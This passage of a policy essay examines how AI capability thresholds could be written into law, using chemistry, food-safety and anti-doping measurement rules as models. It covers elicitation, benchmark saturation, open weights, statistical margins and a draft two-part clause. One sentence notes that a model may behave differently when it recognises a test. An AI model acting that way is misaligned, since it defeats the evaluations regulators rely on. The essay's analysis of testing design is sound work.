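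Pretraining loss has a similar problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model divides a page into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another divides it into 300 with an average loss of 0.6. Both have a total loss of 180, so they predict the page equally well, but a rule that stopped training once loss fell below 0.7 per token would stop only the second. Counting loss per character would fix this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that even OpenAI's figures for its own models don't correct for a change in how those models split text.

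All this supports Perrier's argument in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it. A capability score is therefore a method-defined quantity, like oxygen demand.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because an AI test has two parts. The tasks and their scoring rules define what the test measures. Elicitation determines how close the tester gets to the model's highest possible score on those tasks within a given budget. Changing the tasks changes the meaning of the threshold, but improving only the elicitation gives the tester a better measurement of the same thing. A legislator can therefore fix the tasks and leave the elicitation open.

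The division isn't perfect, because extra training is a form of elicitation but can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. In that case, the test creates the ability it was meant to measure. The new ability should still count if attackers could do the same training.

Fixed AI tests become less useful over time in ways that reference methods in chemistry don't. Test questions leak onto the internet and into training data, so a later model may have seen the answers. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Models also soon become too capable for a fixed test to measure their progress, whereas European water suppliers have had the same pesticide limit since 1980. An Anthropic text reposted by 53AI says that models reproduced published research in about 20 percent of cases on a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

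AI models are easier to retest than urine samples because a saved copy of a model never runs out. If a retest comes back positive and people can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can strip out safeguards, so the retest can only warn defenders and inform the next release. A model with open weights therefore needs a wider margin below the threshold before release.

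### Which legal devices would work?

*Performance criteria* would transfer well to AI if regulators applied them to testers. European food laboratories must show that they can find a known amount of a drug. An AI tester could qualify by matching, within a stated margin, the best score anyone has obtained from an archived model. This wouldn't prove that the tester can get the best possible performance from a new model, but it would exclude incompetent testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and predicts that better methods would reduce the need for large safety margins.

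A minimum level of effort for AI testing would be similar to the concentration that every official food laboratory must be able to detect. It would specify the number of tokens per task, the number of attempts and whether the tester must try further training. In European food law, the minimum for laboratories turned into a limit for food. The similar danger for AI is that developers under pressure will do only the minimum, unless results from more thorough testers also count.

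A review every six years, as for American drinking water, would be far too slow. CORE-Bench would have been useless for most of that time. Reviews could happen every six months, and sooner if any model passes, say, 80 percent of the tasks. Reviewers should also have to act once a test is saturated, since EPA has a duty to review its limits but has still left old ones in place for decades.

When the tasks change, testers should run the old and new versions side by side, as air agencies do with filters and automatic monitors. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that new benchmark versions did not always keep the old scale and that testers changed their protocols. If testers run several archived models on both versions, item response theory can put the two sets of tasks on one scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. But if the new tasks rank the models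 differently, no conversion will preserve the old threshold, and the regulator has to choose a new one openly.

*Reporting levels*, which excuse accidental traces in sport, are less useful. The equivalent in AI would be to ignore a very low success rate, and the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose shows why someone might want to. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent a single lucky attempt from triggering the rule. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt would trigger the rule 18 percent of the time in ten attempts and 64 percent of the time in fifty.

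Requiring two successes in ten would nearly eliminate alarms from such a model, but a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would then go undetected in 38 percent of tests instead of 11 percent. An attacker who can keep trying can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work, so for network attacks it is better to fix the number of attempts and let one success count. A reporting level makes more sense for multiple-choice tests, where a model can score points by guessing.

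The principle against retroactive rules applies partly to AI thresholds. Anti-doping law applies a stricter limit only to later samples, but it allows a better test to expose an old offence. If a better test shows that a released model exceeds the threshold, a developer that tested properly and found nothing is more like an athlete who swallowed a contaminated tablet than one who took steroids, so fining it for the earlier release would be unfair. But it should still have to add safeguards, because people are still using the model and could cause harm with it, whereas a race is over by the time of the retest.

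### An illustrative case

In an invented example, the law requires safeguards once a model succeeds on 50 percent of a set of 400 tasks. Before release, a model scores 35 percent under a fixed protocol. Six months later, an outside team with a better scaffold gets 55 percent from the same model on the same tasks.

| Design | Duty before release | Duty six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-method rule | Run the protocol and publish 35 percent | None, since only the protocol counts |
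| Best-method rule | Search for the strongest elicitation and keep watching for better | Add safeguards or restrict access |
| Best-method rule, open weights | The same | The same on paper, though the developer cannot change copies that others hold |

The developer could truthfully advertise a model as below the threshold under the fixed-method rule, even while attackers used it above the threshold. Under the best-method rule, work by people the developer may never have heard of would trigger a duty that it could not have predicted from its own results.

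Chance also affects these scores. With 400 independent tasks, a score of 55 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 60, just enough to show that the model is over the threshold. With 100 tasks, the same score would have an interval of about 45 to 65, and a regulator that followed WADA in giving the accused the benefit of the doubt would have to let the model pass. Where the possible harm is severe, doubt should count against the model, and a measured 50 percent should be enough to put it over the threshold.

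A legislator could also keep the fixed protocol and lower its threshold. If better elicitation usually adds 20 points, a threshold of 30 percent would have caught this model before release. This rule would be simple, predictable and easy to check. But the gain from elicitation varies between models. A second model that also scores 35 percent might reach only 40 with the best elicitation, and the rule would require safeguards for an ability it doesn't have. The lower threshold is reasonable for models with open weights, where a mistake is permanent, but too crude a measure for other models.

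### A clause in two parts

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests pairing results on unchanging benchmarks with fresh and adversarial tests. A law could do this by giving each kind of test a different job:

1. Before release, and every six months while the model is available, a qualified tester shall run the listed tasks with the strongest elicitation it can find within the stated budget. Results from other qualified testers within that budget also count. If the model succeeds on 50 percent of the tasks or more, the developer shall apply the required safeguards before release or, for a model already available, within 30 days. A developer whose earlier tests complied with this clause shall face no penalty for the earlier period.

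2. On the same dates, the tester shall run the same tasks under the fixed protocol in the annex and publish the score. That score shall not count as evidence that the model is below the threshold.

In the illustrative case, the developer would have to add safeguards after six months but would pay no fine. The fixed score would still be 35 percent, which shows that the model is the same and the elicitation has improved. If a successor scored 52 percent under the fixed protocol and 57 under the best elicitation, most of the change would be in the model. Regulators could also compare companies by their fixed scores without having to account for differences in their testers' skill.

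The second sentence of part 2 would be hard to enforce outside a courtroom. Customers, journalists and the company's own managers will see a published score of 35 percent next to a threshold of 50 percent and conclude that the model is safe. The regulator could reduce the confusion by publishing both scores together.

Part 1 depends on testers who want to find something. A developer knows its model best but has good reason not to look too hard, so the clause lets outsiders' results count. But outsiders need deep access and have smaller budgets than the developer, which may also restrict what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Public money for testers would help more than adding to the clause.

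The token budget is another weak point. Any budget will be too low for some attackers, and as computation gets cheaper, the same money will buy more tokens each year. The regulator would have to raise the budget at each review, which tightens the rule in practice even though the threshold stays at 50 percent, so companies could fairly ask for notice of each increase.

The clause would work best for cybersecurity, where software can check whether an attack succeeded. In biology, no task set covers the later stages of an attack, so part 1 would precisely measure the wrong abilities. In AI research, the tasks that a computer can score leave out much of the judgement that researchers use. In all three fields, somebody still has to justify the 50 percent figure. Unless the regulator can connect success on the tasks to harm outside the test, the figure will be as arbitrary as the old European limits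 that were based on what instruments could measure, even if testers measure against it carefully.
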